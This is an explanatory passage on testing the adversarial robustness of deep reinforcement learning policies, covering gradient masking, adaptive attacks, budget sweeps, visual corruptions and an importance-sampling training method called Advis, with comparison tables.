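Some defences stop gradient attacks without making actions harder to flip. For example, if a DQN's owner multiplies all its Q-values by 10,000, the policy chooses the same actions as before, and the same perturbations flip them. But Q-values of 1.00 and 0.92 become 10,000 and 9,200, and softmax gives the second action a probability of about *e* to the power of −800, which a computer rounds to zero. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are then zero, so FGSM and PGD can't use the gradient to choose how to change the input.

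A tester who looked only at these attacks would conclude that the policy was perfectly robust. But an attacker could still flip the action as easily as before by using the margin instead of the loss, since the gradient would have the same signs as before and be 10,000 times as large.

Rounding the inputs also hides the gradient. If the program rounds each input to one decimal place, the output is constant between rounding thresholds, so the gradient there is zero. But an input of 0.349 has to rise by only 0.002 to be rounded to 0.4 instead of 0.3. Training can also hide the gradient by accident. A network trained against a one-step attack can lower its loss by curving its output near each training observation, so that the gradient points the wrong way even though a small input change can still flip the action.

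Attacks that don't use the policy's gradient, such as random search or a transfer attack, can reveal that a white-box attack has missed harmful perturbations. If one of them does more damage than the white-box attack, as SimBA did compared with PGD on the simulated robots, the white-box attack's failure is weak evidence that the policy is robust.

When Zhang and colleagues attacked the ordinary Ant policy with MAD, using its real weights did more damage than using a copy trained from recordings. Against the regularised policy, using the copy did more damage, with a return of 4,079 compared with 4,662 for the real weights.

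This doesn't prove that the regulariser hides gradients. MAD looks for the largest change in the action, and once the regulariser has made all the changes small, the largest one may not be the most harmful. Running the attack with more steps, random starting points and a different objective would help distinguish the explanations. A certificate from bound propagation avoids the problem, because it doesn't depend on an attacker finding the right direction.

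### Designing a test

A test that could catch these problems might go as follows:

1. State what the attacker has, including weights, scores, queries, recordings and time in the environment.
2. Measure the return without an attack and under random noise of the same size.
3. Run several attacks that search in different ways, such as PGD on the margin, a transfer attack, a random search and a learned adversary, and check that each works on an undefended policy.
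4. Adapt the attacks to the defence and tune them separately for each policy.
5. Repeat the attacks at a range of budgets.
6. Report both the return and how often the action flips, or how far it moves if it is continuous.

Testing a range of budgets matters because one policy may be better at a small budget and another at a large one. If policy A earns a return of 900 at a budget of 0.01 and 100 at 0.02, and policy B earns 800 and 600, a test at 0.01 alone would favour A. Testing several budgets also helps check the attack. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the worst possible return can't rise as the budget grows. If the measured return rises by more than chance would explain, the attack is missing harmful perturbations. Likewise, if the attacker can replace the observation with any other and still can't flip the action, either the policy ignores its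 input or the attack is broken.

The percentage of its return that a policy keeps under attack can be misleading. In the 2020 experiments, a Hopper policy trained with every step under attack earned 6.1 undisturbed and 3.6 under the strongest attack, so it kept 59% of its return even though it could barely move. A regularised policy kept only 40%, but it still earned 1,403, down from 3,523. The returns themselves make this difference obvious, and the flip rate shows whether a policy keeps its return because its actions stay the same or because the changed actions happen to be harmless.

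An attacker adapts an attack by working around the specific defence. If the defence rounds the policy's inputs, the attacker can ignore the rounding when computing gradients. If the policy adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. If the policy has a memory, a perturbation can also affect later decisions, so the attacker has to plan ahead or learn by playing against it.

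*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) shows that the best settings for an attack differ between defences. The paper tests six defences against 432 versions of PA-AD that differ only in their training settings. The strongest 5% of versions (about 22) against each defence had little overlap with the strongest 5% against the others. A tester who tunes an attack on one policy and reuses it on another will therefore often underestimate how vulnerable the second policy is.

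They also warn against averaging a policy's return over attackers. In one comparison of five policies, both the mean and the median were higher for a policy that failed badly under some attacks than for one that never did. They recommend using the lowest return or the average over the worst few percent of attackers. The right percentage depends on how much harm a rare failure would do.

Thorough testing takes a lot of computation. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 learned attackers per policy, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work, and needed about 8,300 processor-hours per robot to test six methods. Randomly sampling 56 settings produced an attack nearly as strong as the strongest Robust Sarsa attack from their full search, so a smaller test may be enough for some attacks. They also found a programming error in the noisy gradient search of the original regulariser code, which later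 projects had copied.

### Brightness, blur and rotation

A policy can pass all these tests and still fail under changes that no attacker computed. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, argues that training against small worst-case perturbations can make a policy more fragile to ordinary visual changes. She compared policies trained with standard double DQN, a refinement of DQN, with policies trained using either the state-adversarial regulariser or RADIAL, which penalises overlap between the bounds on different actions' Q-values.

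Her changes require no knowledge of the policy. They include brightening the image, rotating it slightly, shifting it by a pixel or two, blurring it, and adding compression artefacts. The table gives the share of the achievable score that each policy lost in BankHeist, averaged over ten runs.

| Change | Ordinary | Regularised | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 97% | 88% | 96% |
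| Compression artefacts | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| Blur | 98% | **0.3%** | 99% |
| Rotation by 1.4 degrees | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Shift by one pixel each way | 99% | 100% | 100% |

These figures show that robust training gives little protection against most of the changes, but they don't show that it makes policies worse. Nearly every policy collapsed. The clearest exception was blur, which barely affected the regularised policy. Korkmaz had used the same strengths to test ordinary policies, and didn't adjust them to find the robust policies' weak points.

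Her claim that ordinary policies are more robust rests mainly on another experiment, in which she varied the strength of each change. Raising the brightness by 3.1 to 20 made the robustly trained policies collapse but barely affected ordinary ones. If the pixels ran from 0 to 255, as her settings suggest, even the smallest increase was three times the limit of one grey level that Zhang and colleagues had trained for. The result therefore doesn't contradict their certificates, but it does show that such a limit can be too small to cover changes a person would hardly notice.

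Korkmaz explains this by spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across the picture. Computed perturbations mostly add fine detail that varies from pixel to pixel, while a change in brightness affects the whole picture evenly. Training against fine detail might leave a policy more sensitive to broad changes. Her measurements confirm that the two kinds of change differ in frequency, but they don't show whether this difference causes the policies to fail. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) repeats the argument that certified training limits how well policies generalise.

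A later benchmark, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), found more favourable results. It compared 14 robust training methods with six ordinary ones on tasks such as walking, handling objects and driving, with changes to the observations, actions, physics and timing. The robust methods scored higher on average at every level of disturbance, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe, on a scale where 100 is a fixed reference score. These tasks differ from Korkmaz's Atari games, so both findings could be right.

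Chen and colleagues also found that the disturbance a method was designed for didn't reliably predict where it worked best. The combination of ATLA and the regulariser was designed for changes in observations, but it did best on changes to both observations and actions. Training in simulators with varied physics did best when the physics changed.

### Estimating the worst case from ordinary play

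Andam and colleagues propose a training method called Advis, which trains no attacker and needs no extra time in the environment. It estimates from ordinary play how well the policy would have done under attack:

1. The policy plays normally, and the program records its actions and rewards.
2. For each action that turned out better than expected, bound propagation gives an estimate of how unlikely an attacker could have made it. For each action that turned out worse, it gives an estimate of how likely.
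3. The program divides this worst-case likelihood by the actual one and multiplies the ratios along the recorded sequence.
4. It weights the recorded return by the product, and training then raises the estimated return or narrows its gap to the normal return.

If a sequence has two actions with ratios of 0.8 and 0.6, its weight is 0.48, and a return of 100 counts as 48. The weights account for damage that builds up over several steps, which the state-adversarial regulariser does not. But they soon become extreme. A ratio of 0.99 at each of 1,000 steps gives a weight of about 0.00004. Advis therefore uses short stretches of play, raises the budget gradually during training, and can rescale the weights to reduce their variation.

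The table compares it with earlier methods. PA-ATLA is ATLA with PA-AD as the attacker, and WocaR trains an extra network to estimate the policy's worst-case value. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under any of the learned attackers.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
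| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / **4,111** | 2,600 / **1,569** | 4,627 / **2,155** |

Advis has the highest worst-case return on all three robots, although its lead over RADIAL on HalfCheetah is only 2%. On Hopper and Walker, its robustness comes with a lower return when nobody attacks. But on Walker, the state-adversarial regulariser does better than Advis when returns are averaged over more than the worst 2% of attackers.

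Andam and colleagues reimplemented all the earlier methods and tested each one separately, so ATLA ran without the regulariser, although the two combined had been the strongest method in 2021. They also left out a 2025 method, adversarial counterfactual error, because it hadn't learned the tasks after 2 million steps. Even if Advis is the strongest method in this comparison, it may not be the strongest available.
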